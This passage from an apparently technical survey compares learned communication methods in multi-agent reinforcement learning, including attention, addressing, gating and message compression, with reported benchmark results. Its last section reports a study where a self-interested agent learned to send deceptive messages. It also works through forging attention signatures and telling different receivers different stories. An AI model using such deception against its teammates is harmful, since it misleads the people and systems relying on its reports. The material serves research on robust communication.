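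| | Traffic, medium (success) | 77.0 ± 5.3% | 71.0 ± 2.9% |
| | Predator-prey, medium (steps, lower is better) | 24.8 ± 1.0 | 17.9 ± 3.5 |

The traffic junction results don't reliably show which of the two methods is better. Attention had its clearest advantage in the chase with six predators, where CommNet did no better than the 13.5 captures made by predators without a channel. Predators chasing different prey need different information, which may be why attention helped. But Rangwala and Williams found that when six agents had to spread out over six landmarks, those without a channel scored better than those using either method.

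The timing of messages may matter more than their weights. TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, and *Decoupling Communication from Policy* notes that extra rounds can make up for the delay but use more bandwidth. The paper's method, SLIM, broadcasts short messages that receivers combine by attention and use within the same step. SLIM succeeded in 99.3% of easy traffic runs and 97.2% of medium ones. It also differs from TarMAC in its training algorithm and in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the delay.

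### Asking a chosen teammate

Explicit addressing can reduce the number of messages as well as their weights. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* presents individually inferred communication (I2C), in which the receiving agent starts the exchange. For each teammate in the agent's field of view, a small network uses the agent's observation and the teammate's identity to estimate whether that teammate is worth asking. If so, the agent sends a single-number request, and the teammate replies with an encoding of its own observation.

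This resembles a handshake because agents send the longer message only after a request. The paper contrasts it with an earlier method, variance-based control, in which an agent first broadcasts to everyone and the others decide whether to reply.

To train the small network, the researchers need to label each pair of agents as worth connecting or not. They use the training-time critic to calculate how much agent j's action affects agent i's choice:

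Iᵢʲ = KL( P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, o) ‖ P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢⱼ, o) )

The symbol o stands for all the agents' observations, a₋ᵢ for the actions of every agent except i, and a₋ᵢⱼ for the actions of every agent except i and j. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If learning j's action shifts i's probabilities for two landmarks from 50–50 to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37. If learning the action changes nothing, the divergence is zero. Pairs whose divergence is above a chosen threshold are treated as worth connecting.

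This label measures the influence of a teammate's action, not the value of the teammate's information. In the search-robot example, a scout's movements barely affect which room the firefighter should enter, so the label could be close to zero even if that scout is the only robot that has seen the fire.

I2C worked well in tasks where agents get in one another's way. In one, seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks, and each could observe its three nearest teammates. I2C agents occupied 6.13 landmarks on average, compared with 4.69 for agents that always asked every teammate in view and 4.79 for agents that asked at random, about as often as I2C did. This is good evidence that the choice of teammate matters, because the methods differ only in whom they ask. I2C agents contacted more than 80% of visible teammates early in a run, when they were choosing landmarks, and about 10% by the end.

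The same test is weak evidence against attention because the TarMAC agents' training seems to have failed. They occupied only 0.88 landmarks, while agents without a channel occupied 4.25.

For the traffic junction, the researchers combined I2C with TarMAC. Each car could decide when to request messages but not from whom, because every request went to all the other cars. The combination reduced communication by about 34% in the medium version and 37% in the hard one. Success rates rose slightly, from 97.6% to 97.9% and from 89.2% to 92.2%, respectively.

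### Learning which links to open

A team can also choose all its links together. In MAGIC, the method introduced in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), a scheduler network takes in a message from every agent and produces a directed graph. For each pair, gᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j may send to agent i and 0 if not. Direction matters because a scout may have something to tell the firefighter without needing anything back.

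Each receiver then uses attention over its open links:

αᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ gᵢₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

where eᵢⱼ is a learned score for the pair. A closed link has a weight of exactly zero, which soft attention alone cannot produce. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, closing the last two links gives weights of 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0. The scheduler makes its binary choices with the Gumbel-softmax, so it can learn from the team's reward along with everything else.

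Niu and colleagues tested MAGIC's scheduler in a simulated football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. The attackers scored in 98.2 ± 1.0% of runs with the scheduler and 91.0 ± 4.6% with every link open. MAGIC also succeeded in 98.0% of hard traffic runs, but this was with the scheduler off and all cars communicating, so the result is evidence for how MAGIC processes messages rather than how it chooses receivers.

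The bandwidth savings are harder to establish. In a small predator-prey game, the scheduler opened 64% of the possible links, counting each agent's link to itself. More importantly, it needs every agent's encoded message before it can decide which links to open, and the first round uses those same messages. If the agents must send these messages to a central scheduler, they use most of the bandwidth before any link closes.

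The same difficulty arises when a threshold replaces the scheduler. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) calculate an attention score for each pair of agents and set it to zero if it falls below a fixed threshold. The remaining scores are used to weight the messages. Each score depends on both agents' messages, so the agents must exchange some information before they can know which messages to leave out.

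### One recipient at a time

SCoUT, the one-recipient method from Vora and colleagues, avoids this because each sender decides alone whether to send and to whom. A team of 100 agents sends at most 100 messages per step, compared with 9,900 deliveries under broadcast. Each recipient uses attention to combine the messages it receives, with its own message vector as the query.

With so many possible recipients, a sender could take a long time to find useful ones by trial and error, so during training SCoUT sorts agents into soft groups every ten steps and calculates an affinity Gᵢⱼ, which is high when i and j belong to similar groups. It adds log Gᵢⱼ to each possible recipient's score before the softmax, which multiplies the odds of choosing that recipient by Gᵢⱼ. If two recipients have equal scores but affinities of 0.8 and 0.1, the sender is eight times as likely to choose the first. Training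 also compares the predicted benefit of the chosen recipient with the average over all possible recipients, so the sender learns whether its choice was better than average.

Vora and colleagues tested SCoUT in Battle, where two teams fight on a grid, and in Pursuit, where agents must surround evaders that move at random. The strongest method they compared it with came from *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. That method uses a rule to decide whom each agent contacts, rather than learning this. It arranges the agents in a numbered ring and links each one to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, forming an exponential graph. With 100 agents, information can reach any agent in at most six hops. The table shows results for a version of this method whose links change over time.

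| Task and measure | Learning agents | SCoUT | Exponential graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, opponents eliminated | 20 | 95% | 11% |
| | 64 | 98% | 94% |
| | 81 | 99% | 72% |
| | 100 | 99% | 75% |
| Pursuit, evaders caught | 20 | 94% | 86% |
| | 40 | 93% | 58% |
| | 60 | 89% | 62% |
| | 80 | 90% | 72% |
| | 100 | 88% | 69% |

SCoUT won every Battle game at every team size. The exponential graph won no games with 20 agents but won between 95% and 96.4% of them with 64 or more. Since it did worst with the smallest team, team size alone can't explain its losses.

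These results show that explicit addressing can work in large teams, but not how much of SCoUT's advantage comes from it. Neither TarMAC nor CommNet was among the competitors. CommFormer, the only attention-based competitor, won no games, but its two largest training runs stopped after about 50% and 35% of the planned steps. SCoUT also has its own training methods, and it was tested without some of them. Without the groups and the critic that depends on them, it caught between 10% and 57% of evaders. Without the method that credits individual messages, it caught between 18% and 72%. Both reduced versions still chose one recipient at a time, so explicit addressing was not enough by itself.

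### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in who chooses the receivers and what information the choice requires. The last column shows the number of messages sent over separate links in one round for a team of n agents.

| Method | Who chooses | What the choice requires | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | No one; receivers set weights | No knowledge of particular receivers | n(n − 1) |
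| I2C | The receiver | Seeing and identifying a teammate | One short request and one reply per chosen pair |
| MAGIC | A shared scheduler | A message from every agent | One per open link, plus what the scheduler needs |
| Exponential graph | A fixed rule | A numbering of the agents | A few per agent |
| SCoUT | The sender | A fixed list of teammates | At most n |

Every transmission on a shared radio channel reaches all agents in range, so explicit addressing saves airtime only if agents send fewer or shorter messages.

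Explicit addressing also makes it harder to change the team. SCoUT's network has one output for each possible recipient, and Vora and colleagues trained it separately for each team size. In I2C, an agent can only ask teammates it sees, so it couldn't ask a scout on another floor. TarMAC has neither restriction. A second firefighter could join the search and, if its query resembled the first one's, give weight to the same smoke reports without any scout knowing it was there.

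## Gates that decide when to send and when to listen

A gate is a learned decision about whether to send, pass on or use a message, and its value is exactly 0 or 1. Softmax attention, by contrast, never gives a message zero weight, so one that scores 10 points below another still gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight.

In a team with a shared reward, these remnants add only a little noise. They matter more when agents partly compete, because some of an agent's state always reaches its rivals and can reveal its strategy. Das and colleagues call this problem "leakage". In TarMAC the leak can become large, since a rival computes its own query and can learn to give the message a large weight. An agent that needs to hide its state therefore needs a gate on the sending side.

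A gate at the receiver can only remove a distraction, because the message has already arrived.

### IC3Net's gate at the sender

IC3Net, from Singh and colleagues, adds a sender's gate to CommNet. At each step, a small network takes in agent j's hidden state hⱼ and outputs the probabilities of communicating and staying silent. The agent draws its gate for the next step, gⱼ, from these probabilities. Agent i then receives

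cᵢ = C · (Σⱼ gⱼ hⱼ) / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over all agents except i, and C is a learned matrix. Each sender has one gate for all receivers, so it can't talk to some and stay silent towards others. The formula also counts closed gates in the average, as CommNet counts near-zero messages, so if only one of ten predators speaks, its message arrives at a ninth of its strength.

IC3Net also differs from CommNet in training each agent on its own reward rather than the team's average. Without individual rewards, agents could not learn to compete.

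Agents can learn to open or close their gates according to their incentives. Singh and colleagues tested when agents fall silent by training predators on the 5×5 grid with a prey that could not move but could send messages. The prey earned 0.05 points per step until a predator reached it, and it learned to stay silent in every setting. The predators kept their gates open almost all the time in the cooperative setting. In the competitive setting, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey.

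There is much less evidence that the gate improves performance. On the 20×20 grid in the mixed setting, ten predators needed 52.4 steps with IC3Net and 76.5 with CommNet. But when the researchers fixed every gate open and kept the individual rewards, the predators needed only 50.2 steps, with a spread of 3.4, so the gain came from the rewards. The rewards also explain IC3Net's lead in the hard traffic junction (72.4% against CommNet's 50.2%), because the researchers had fixed the gates open there too.

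### Gates combined with attention

Das and colleagues replaced IC3Net's averaging of messages with TarMAC's attention. Each agent first decides whether to send a message, and each receiver then weights the messages that were sent. They tested this in the mixed predator-prey setting and averaged the results of three training runs. The table shows the number of steps until all predators reached the prey.

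| Method | 3 agents, 5×5 | 5 agents, 10×10 | 10 agents, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 ± 0.1 | 13.1 ± 0.01 | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 ± 0.02 | 13.0 ± 0.02 | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with attention | 8.31 ± 0.06 | 12.74 ± 0.08 | 41.7 ± 5.8 |
| IC3Net with attention, two rounds | 7.24 ± 0.08 | not tested | 35.6 ± 4.0 |

On the largest grid, attention saved 10.7 steps. If the ranges are standard errors, the uncertainty on that difference is about 6.7 steps, so the result is suggestive at best. Attention and a second round together saved 16.8 steps, which is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison measures what attention adds to a gated team, but not what the gate adds to attention, because no version had attention and individual rewards without a gate.

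### ATOC: opening a group

An agent can also use a gate to start a conversation among several agents. In ATOC, the method that Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced, communication works as follows:

1. Every 15 steps, each agent encodes what it sees and what it intends to do as a vector of 128 numbers. A gate network takes in this vector and outputs the probability that communication would help.
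2. If the answer is yes, the agent becomes an initiator. It picks a limited number of agents within its view, starting with those that no other initiator has chosen and preferring the nearest.
3. A recurrent network reads the vectors of the whole group in both directions and returns a combined vector to each member, which uses it to choose its actions. The group stays together for 15 steps.

An agent that belongs to two groups takes part in them one after the other, so it carries information from the first to the second.

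Jiang and Lu train the gate as a classifier. For each group, they use the critic to compare the actions its members chose after communicating with the actions they would have chosen alone. The difference in average Q, ΔQ, estimates how much the conversation helped. At the end of a run, they rescale all the differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and train the gate to output these values. If three conversations changed Q by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. Because the labels are relative, a conversation that lowered Q can still get a label of 1 if every other conversation in the run lowered it more.

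In the main test, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Jiang and Lu then ran the agents, with no further training, in a world with 100 of each.

| Method | Landmarks occupied, 50 agents | Collisions, 50 agents | Landmarks occupied, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOC | 92% | 13 | 89% |
| ATOC, channel switched off after training | 40% | 47 | not reported |
| Same agents trained without a channel | 22% | 32 | 25% |
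| CommNet | 12% | 59 | 17% |

Communication clearly helped ATOC's agents, while CommNet's averaging over 49 other agents was worse than no communication. But ATOC differs from CommNet in more than its gate. Its agents also talk only to neighbours, and Jiang and Lu attribute its success partly to nearby agents having more useful information. Isolating the gate's effect would have required a version of ATOC in which every agent always talked to its neighbours.

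### G2ANet: choosing whom to listen to

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, put the gate at the receiver and follow it with attention, to stop irrelevant agents from taking a share of the weight. Their method, G2ANet, has two stages. A hard stage sets a gate gᵢⱼ to 0 or 1 for each pair of agents, and a soft stage then computes attention weights αᵢⱼ. Agent i receives

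xᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The network that sets the gates processes agent i's pairings with all the other agents in sequence, forwards and backwards, so whether i listens to j can depend on what another agent, k, could contribute. This matters because a gate that evaluates each message separately may drop messages that are useful only together.

G2ANet's published formula weakens the hard stage because it multiplies each attention score by the gate before taking the exponential. Since exp(0) is 1, a closed link still counts in the softmax as though its score were 0. If the firefighter's scores are again 2, 0, 0 and 0 and the last two links are closed, MAGIC's formula gives the two open links weights of 0.88 and 0.12. G2ANet's gives them 0.71 and 0.10, and the rest goes to messages that the gate then removes.

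Liu and colleagues tested the method in the traffic junction with cars that could see only their own cell, and averaged ten runs:

| Version | CommNet | IC3Net | G2ANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (success) | 93.5% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Medium (success) | 78.8% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Hard (success) | 6.5% | 70.9% | 82.3% |

G2ANet's lead over IC3Net grew from about 6 points to 11 as the task became harder. The test did not include G2ANet with only its soft stage, so the lead could come from attention as easily as from the gates. CommNet's 6.5% is far below the 50.2% that Singh and colleagues measured with the same restricted view, which shows that these scores depend heavily on training details.

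G2ANet doesn't reduce traffic either, because its gate network, like MAGIC's scheduler, first needs something from every agent.

### Training a yes-or-no choice

A gate blocks backpropagation, as a one-bit message does. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes relaxations that restore it. ATOC avoids the problem by training its gate on labels. Most other methods use one of two techniques.

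The first is the policy gradient, which IC3Net uses. As in RIAL, the agent treats its choice as an action and learns it from the reward. This feedback is correct on average but very noisy, because the reward also depends on everything else the agents did.

The other technique is the Gumbel-softmax. The network gives each option, open and closed, a score. Write x for the two scores, add random noise ε from the Gumbel distribution to each, and compute

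y = softmax((x + ε) / τ)

Picking the option with the higher noisy score is the same as drawing at random with softmax probabilities. The lower the temperature τ, the closer y comes to this hard choice. If the noisy scores are 1 and 0, y is (0.73, 0.27) at a temperature of 1 and (0.99995, 0.00005) at 0.1. The straight-through version uses a true 0 or 1 but takes its derivatives from y, so the receiver's error can still be used to train the gate.

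Training can collapse into silence. Early on, messages are meaningless and receivers ignore them, so if sending is penalized, agents soon learn to keep the gate closed. They can't easily recover. The receiver gets g·v, where g is the gate's value and v is the content of the message, and the derivative of g·v with respect to v is g. When the gate is closed, g is zero, so the content doesn't improve and the agent has no reason to start sending.

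When sending messages carries no penalty, agents that share a reward lose nothing by communicating, so their gates stay open. Singh and colleagues recommend fixing the gate at 1 in cooperative tasks, which speeds up training.

Vijay and colleagues measured both problems in their game Secret, where one agent knows which action pays and has to tell four others. One broadcast is enough, and it counts as four messages, one per receiver. With IC3Net's gates and no penalty for sending, the agent with the secret still sent about 64 of a possible 76 messages, and each of the others sent about 46, though they had nothing to tell.

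Their own method, ECNet, subtracts a price λ for every message from the training objective. Gates that learn by policy gradient are trained on the average reward of all the agents, since a sender judged on its own score would get no credit for helping others. Two further measures keep the channel alive:

- Half of all training runs carry no price, and a flag in each agent's observation shows which kind of run it is in. Agents can therefore learn to send useful messages in the free runs and to economize in the others.
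- When no new message arrives, the receiver gets the last one again.

The free runs helped with both gate-training techniques, and without them CommNet with Gumbel-softmax gates stopped communicating. With policy-gradient gates, the best team cut the secret-holder's messages to 6.5 and the others' to zero. Its receivers scored 17.1 points, compared with 17.9 for the same design without gates and 19.0 for ungated CommNet.

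### How far teams can cut their messages

Vijay and colleagues also tried several penalties for sending messages and both kinds of gate in their game with ten predators and one prey. The table gives the average number of messages each agent sent per run.

| Receiver's method | Gate | Success | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | none | 14 ± 6% | 0 |
| TarMAC | none | 81 ± 7% | 711 |
| | Gumbel-softmax, low price | 83 ± 5% | 182 |
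| | Policy gradient, low price | 66 ± 16% | 72 |
| | Gumbel-softmax, high price | 21 ± 7% | 7 |
| | Policy gradient, high price | 31 ± 19% | 4 |
| CommNet | none | 79 ± 7% | 711 |
| | Gumbel-softmax, low price | 50 ± 8% | 89 |
| | Gumbel-softmax, high price | 59 ± 8% | 25 |

With TarMAC and a low penalty for sending messages, the predators sent about a quarter as many messages with no loss of success. The paper's headline claim of a 75% reduction comes from this result, the best of many combinations. The result also depended on repeating old messages, and that team failed to train without the repetition. CommNet lost 29 points at the low penalty and, oddly, did a little better at the high one. Below about 100 messages, every version did clearly worse than its ungated counterpart.

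A gate that reduces messages hasn't necessarily learned good timing, since dropping messages at random might work just as well. Vijay and colleagues tested this in a task where two agents each know only the other's destination, which sometimes moves. With the channel always open, the agents took 14.8 steps to finish. They took 16.4 with a learned gate open 29% of the time, compared with 22.2 with a random gate open 30% of the time. Learning helped more when messages were scarcer. With the gates open about 15% of the time, the agents took 17.9 steps with the learned gate and 29.4 with the random one. Learning mattered less when messages were more frequent. A random gate open half the time needed 18.7 steps, not much more than the 16.5 reported for ETC-Net, an earlier learned method that sent messages at 46% of steps.

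Teams can also save by sending shorter messages. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, let agents choose the precision of every number they send. The sender adds random noise to a number z, rounds the result to the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ, and transmits the position of that point as a whole number. The receiver generates the same noise from a synchronized random number generator and subtracts it. With a spacing of 1 and noise of 0.4, for example, the sender turns 2.3 into 2.7 and transmits 3, and the receiver recovers 2.6. The remaining error doesn't depend on z, so feedback passes through the rounding unchanged. Training adds a price of

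log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

for each number, which approximates its length in bits. A zero is free, and a number 3.5 grid steps from zero costs 3 bits.

In a small test, a speaker told a listener which cell of an 8×8 grid was the goal. The speaker learned to send about 0.25 bits for the goal that came up in 51.5% of runs and almost 16 bits for one that came up in 0.3%. A fixed-length code would need 6 bits for each. Sending so little for the common goal works like a gate, because the listener can learn to go there unless told otherwise.

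Kapoor and colleagues added this channel to IC3Net, TarMAC, G2ANet, MAGIC and a general-purpose transformer network. In nearly every case, agents sent about a tenth as many bits or fewer, compared with messages that used 32 bits per number. Success rates usually didn't change significantly, but some fell and others rose. In the hard traffic junction, TarMAC's success rate fell by 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 10.7%) with a twelvefold reduction in bits, while IC3Net's rose by 6.0%. The transformer team used about 180,000 times fewer bits on the same task with no measurable loss of success, so its agents can't have needed to communicate much. In hard predator-prey, its success rate fell by 9.7% with a 7,600-fold reduction. The football results are too noisy to show whether performance suffered. MAGIC's confidence interval, for example, runs from a 69% drop to a 751% gain.

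Reducing communication this way carries a risk that the tests don't measure. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* points out that a team that has learned to compress its messages isn't necessarily robust to losing them. If the agent with the secret broadcasts once and the broadcast fails, its teammates have to guess.

### Gating on disagreement

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, proposed replacing IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule: agents should talk when they disagree. Each agent passes its hidden state through a small layer and a softmax to get a belief bᵢ, a probability distribution over eight categories. The categories have no set meaning. Agent i communicates with agent j at step t if

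KL(bᵢ(t−1) ‖ bⱼ(t−1)) > ε

where ε is a threshold and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the same measure that I2C uses for its labels. Using beliefs from the previous step avoids a circle in which agents would need to communicate to find out whether to communicate. It doesn't remove the need to share beliefs, though. Agent i still has to get bⱼ from somewhere, so a real team would have to exchange eight numbers per agent at every step. That is cheap next to a hidden state of 128 numbers, but it isn't silence.

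All beliefs start out uniform, so every divergence is zero and, by the formula, every gate is shut at the first step. Kaman, however, describes all agents as communicating then. The divergence also depends on the order of the two beliefs. Suppose there are only two categories, and a scout's belief is (0.9, 0.1) while the firefighter's is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 0.37 from scout to firefighter and 0.51 in the other direction. At a threshold of 0.5, only the firefighter sends a message, even though only the scout has any information to share.

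Kaman tested the rule in mixed predator-prey with five training runs per setting:

| Method | 10×10: steps | 10×10: success | 20×20: steps | 20×20: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 27.2 ± 0.4 | 89 ± 3% | 75.3 ± 1.8 | 31 ± 9% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.1 | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 86 ± 6% | 75.5 ± 1.9 | 28 ± 11% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.3 | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 85 ± 2% | 74.2 ± 1.2 | 35 ± 5% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.5 | 28.1 ± 1.1 | 87 ± 3% | 73.8 ± 1.2 | 42 ± 4% |
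| Belief gate, ε = 1.0 | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 87 ± 1% | 75.6 ± 1.5 | 35 ± 9% |

The belief gate did slightly worse than IC3Net on the smaller grid. On the larger one, with a threshold of 0.5, its success rate was 11 points higher but it took only 1.5 fewer steps, and 0.5 was the best of four thresholds compared on that same task. IC3Net was also a weak baseline here, since Kaman could not reproduce the 52.4 steps that Singh and colleagues reported, and all the versions in the table came close to the limit of 80 steps. Over the course of training, the share of open gates varied more with the belief gate at 0.5 than with IC3Net (a standard deviation of 0.171 against 0.146), contrary to the paper's argument that the belief gate should be steadier.

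A third test, in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, is hard to reconcile with Kaman's explanation. The belief gate beat IC3Net by about 12 points of reward at a threshold of 1.0, yet it never closed at any threshold. Kaman credits the belief layer with improving the agents' internal representations. But the threshold should make no difference if the gate is always open, and scores still ranged from −237.5 at a threshold of 0.5 to −218.3 at 1.0. Some of the lead over IC3Net must therefore come from chance or other differences between the runs. Some of the rest may come from combining an open channel with individual rewards, which also matched the learned gate in Singh and colleagues' own control.

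Disagreement is an imperfect guide to the value of a message. The firefighter and the defuser may disagree about the bomb for the whole search, even though the firefighter doesn't need to hear about it. And if two scouts each have independent evidence that the fire is 80% likely to be in the east, their gates stay shut because their beliefs are identical, although sharing their evidence could make them 94% sure.

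### Pruning links between language models

In teams of language models, every message uses tokens, and designers usually decide by hand which model talks to which. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*, train a network to make that choice for each task. The network removes some agents and gives each link between the rest a weight from 0 to 1. For a mathematics problem, it might keep the agent acting as a maths solver and drop the one acting as an insect researcher.

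Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers sample many teams from a fixed pool of agents, tune each team's links on a type of task, and keep the two most accurate teams. This gave them 460 examples in general reasoning, mathematics and programming. In the second stage, a graph neural network takes in descriptions of the task and the agents and learns to reproduce the successful teams, with a penalty for every extra agent. It keeps an agent if its output for that agent is at least 0.5. A two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax handles the discrete choices, and its temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 so that the network tries many teams early in training and makes more consistent choices later.

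Li and colleagues report accuracy gains of 2.58% to 9.84% across six benchmarks, with more than 90% fewer tokens. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which averaged 84.8% on these benchmarks by itself. Two multi-agent systems with fixed designs, MacNet and AgentVerse, averaged 85.5% and 86.9%. These small gains from conversation make it less surprising that a team could drop most of it without losing accuracy.

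This pruning happens once, before the agents start work. The team then keeps the same links whatever its members find out, whereas IC3Net's predators can stop talking when they reach the prey. If an agent that was cut off because it looked irrelevant turns out to have a fact the others need, they have no way to ask for it.

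## What a misleading sender can do with each kind of channel

Suppose the fire is in the west, but scout C's message to the firefighter means "the fire is on the east side". Interference may have garbled a correct report, or C may have misjudged the location because of soot on its camera. C may also have its own reward and gain when the firefighter goes the wrong way, or an intruder may have taken control of C to make the team fail.

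The firefighter receives the same message in all four cases, but the errors follow different patterns. Noise usually changes from one transmission to the next, so C can repeat its report and the firefighter can average the copies. A dirty lens causes the same mistake every time, so only another scout's report can correct it. Neither error depends on how the firefighter will respond, but a self-interested sender or an attacker chooses a false report for its effect on the firefighter and can save it for when it matters most. The self-interested sender still tells the truth when that benefits it more, while the attacker gains from the team's losses.

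What an attacker can do also depends on what it knows. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) sorts uncooperative senders into four types. A faulty sender pursues no goal. A naive one knows how the team encodes and acts on messages, but not that anyone might check them. A cautious one suspects a check and keeps its messages within the range that honest agents send. An omniscient one knows the exact check and optimizes against it. A defence that catches naive liars may therefore miss cautious ones. All four types are Byzantine agents, a term for agents that may behave in any way.

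### An agent that learned to lie

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that learned to mislead its teammates, even though they never rewarded it for deception. Their agents moved on a grid, exchanged continuous vectors with others in range, and pooled what they received. The experiment had three stages:

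1. The researchers trained a cooperative team to maximize the sum of all its members' rewards.
2. They replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained only the newcomer, keeping its teammates' networks fixed. In one version it could send messages, and in the other it could not.
3. They let the team resume training with the self-interested agent present.

In the coverage task, six agents explored a grid, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. In split coverage, only cells on the right side counted. In path planning, 16 agents each earned a reward for every step spent at their own goal, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test runs.

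| Task | Whose return | All cooperative | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Newcomer | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Newcomer | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Newcomer | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

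Sending messages raised the newcomer's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In path planning, a selfish agent that sent no messages barely harmed its teammates, so nearly all the damage came from its messages. Fully cooperative teams with no channel scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4, more than the teams that listened to the newcomer. The scores don't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

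To check that the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. When they applied it to the newcomer's messages, the reconstructions were wrong. That alone could mean that the newcomer used a different code, but its teammates' networks were fixed and could decode only the old code, and their internal estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong.

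The newcomer had an unusual advantage in training. Its weights θₙ followed the gradient

E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ]

where z stands for all the agents' observations, the derivatives are with respect to θₙ, and Aₙ is how much better the newcomer did than expected. The sum runs over every agent, so the newcomer received detailed feedback on how its messages changed its teammates' actions. An outsider without access to the teammates' networks would have to learn from the reward alone, which is slower and noisier.

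The agent also needed an incentive to mislead. When the researchers divided the grid so that the newcomer and the team no longer competed for the same cells, the newcomer's messages made no difference to anyone's performance. But even with competition, the prey and the competitive predators that Singh and colleagues trained learned to stay silent rather than mislead. One likely reason is that all those agents learned together, so the receivers could stop responding to messages that hurt them, whereas the newcomer's teammates could not.

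Once the team could adapt, it recovered most of its loss, and the newcomer earned less than it had by staying silent. This defence requires retraining with that particular liar present. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not resolve what happens when both sides keep adapting. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence without retraining, based on neighbours' observed actions.

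### How a sender can forge relevance

Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents pooled messages without attention. Attention gives a misleading sender a second way to influence a receiver, because in TarMAC the sender writes both the content of the message and the signature that determines its weight. The weight measures the message's relevance, not its reliability, so a firefighter can give a false report about the fire as much weight as a true one.

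Forging a signature can be easy. TarMAC broadcasts every message, so scout C receives scout A's signature and can copy it. If A's signature scores 2 with the firefighter, so does the copy. The score is proportional to the length of the signature, so if C multiplies all 16 numbers by 2.5, its message scores 5. Suppose the honest messages from A, B and the defuser score 2, 1 and 1, and leave out the firefighter's own message. C's attention weight is then

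e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹ + e¹) = 148.4 / 161.2 ≈ 0.92

A's message gets about 0.05, and the other two get less than 0.02 each. If the honest robots all send −1 for "west" and C sends +1 for "east", the weighted sum is +0.84, and the firefighter goes east. Under averaging, C's weight would be 0.25 and the sum would be −0.5, so the firefighter would go west. In a larger team with 19 honest messages that score 1 each, the same forged signature gets 74% of the weight, compared with 5% under averaging.

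C can also mislead an average by exaggerating its value. If C sends +6.36 where an honest scout would send +1 or −1, the average of the four messages is also +0.84. When values have no limit, one liar can move the average any distance. Averaging limits a liar only if the channel restricts the values, for example to bits or to the range from −1 to 1. A liar among n senders can then shift the average by at most 2/n. Attention needs a limit on the scores as well. If no score could exceed 2, C's share in the four-message example would fall from 92% to 37%.

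Mitchell and colleagues also distinguish a neighbour's importance from its truthfulness. Their filter replaces the ordinary attention coefficient, which they describe as a measure of importance, with an estimate of the probability that the neighbour is telling the truth.

A misleading sender can manipulate a gate or link when the decision to open it depends on information the sender supplies. In IC3Net, the sender controls its own gate, so a liar can keep it open, or close it to withhold something the team needs. MAGIC's scheduler chooses links based on the agents' encoded messages, so a liar can try to craft a message that opens its links. I2C is harder to exploit because the receiver decides whom to ask based on its own observation and the teammate's identity. A liar has to wait for a request, though its reply can still be false. The exponential graph fixes every link in advance, but it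 relies on agents to relay information, and a dishonest agent can alter what it relays.

### Public and private messages

If C can send separate messages, it can equivocate, which means telling different receivers different things about the same fact. For example, it can tell the firefighter "east" and the defuser "west", and each may find its own version plausible. Suppose a jammed door takes two robots to open. If C sends both to the same wrong location, they can still try the next door together, but if it sends them to different places, neither can open a jammed door alone.

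A public message holds the sender to one story, which can also change whether it has any reason to lie. Economists study this question with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing, bind no one and can't be verified. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, consider a sender who knows whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, and two receivers, Q and R, who don't. Each receiver chooses action 1 or 2 and does best when the action matches the state. The sender's payoff from each receiver depends on whether the match occurs:

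| True state | Q's action matches | R's action matches | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ | w₁ | 0 |
| 2 | v₂ | w₂ | 0 |

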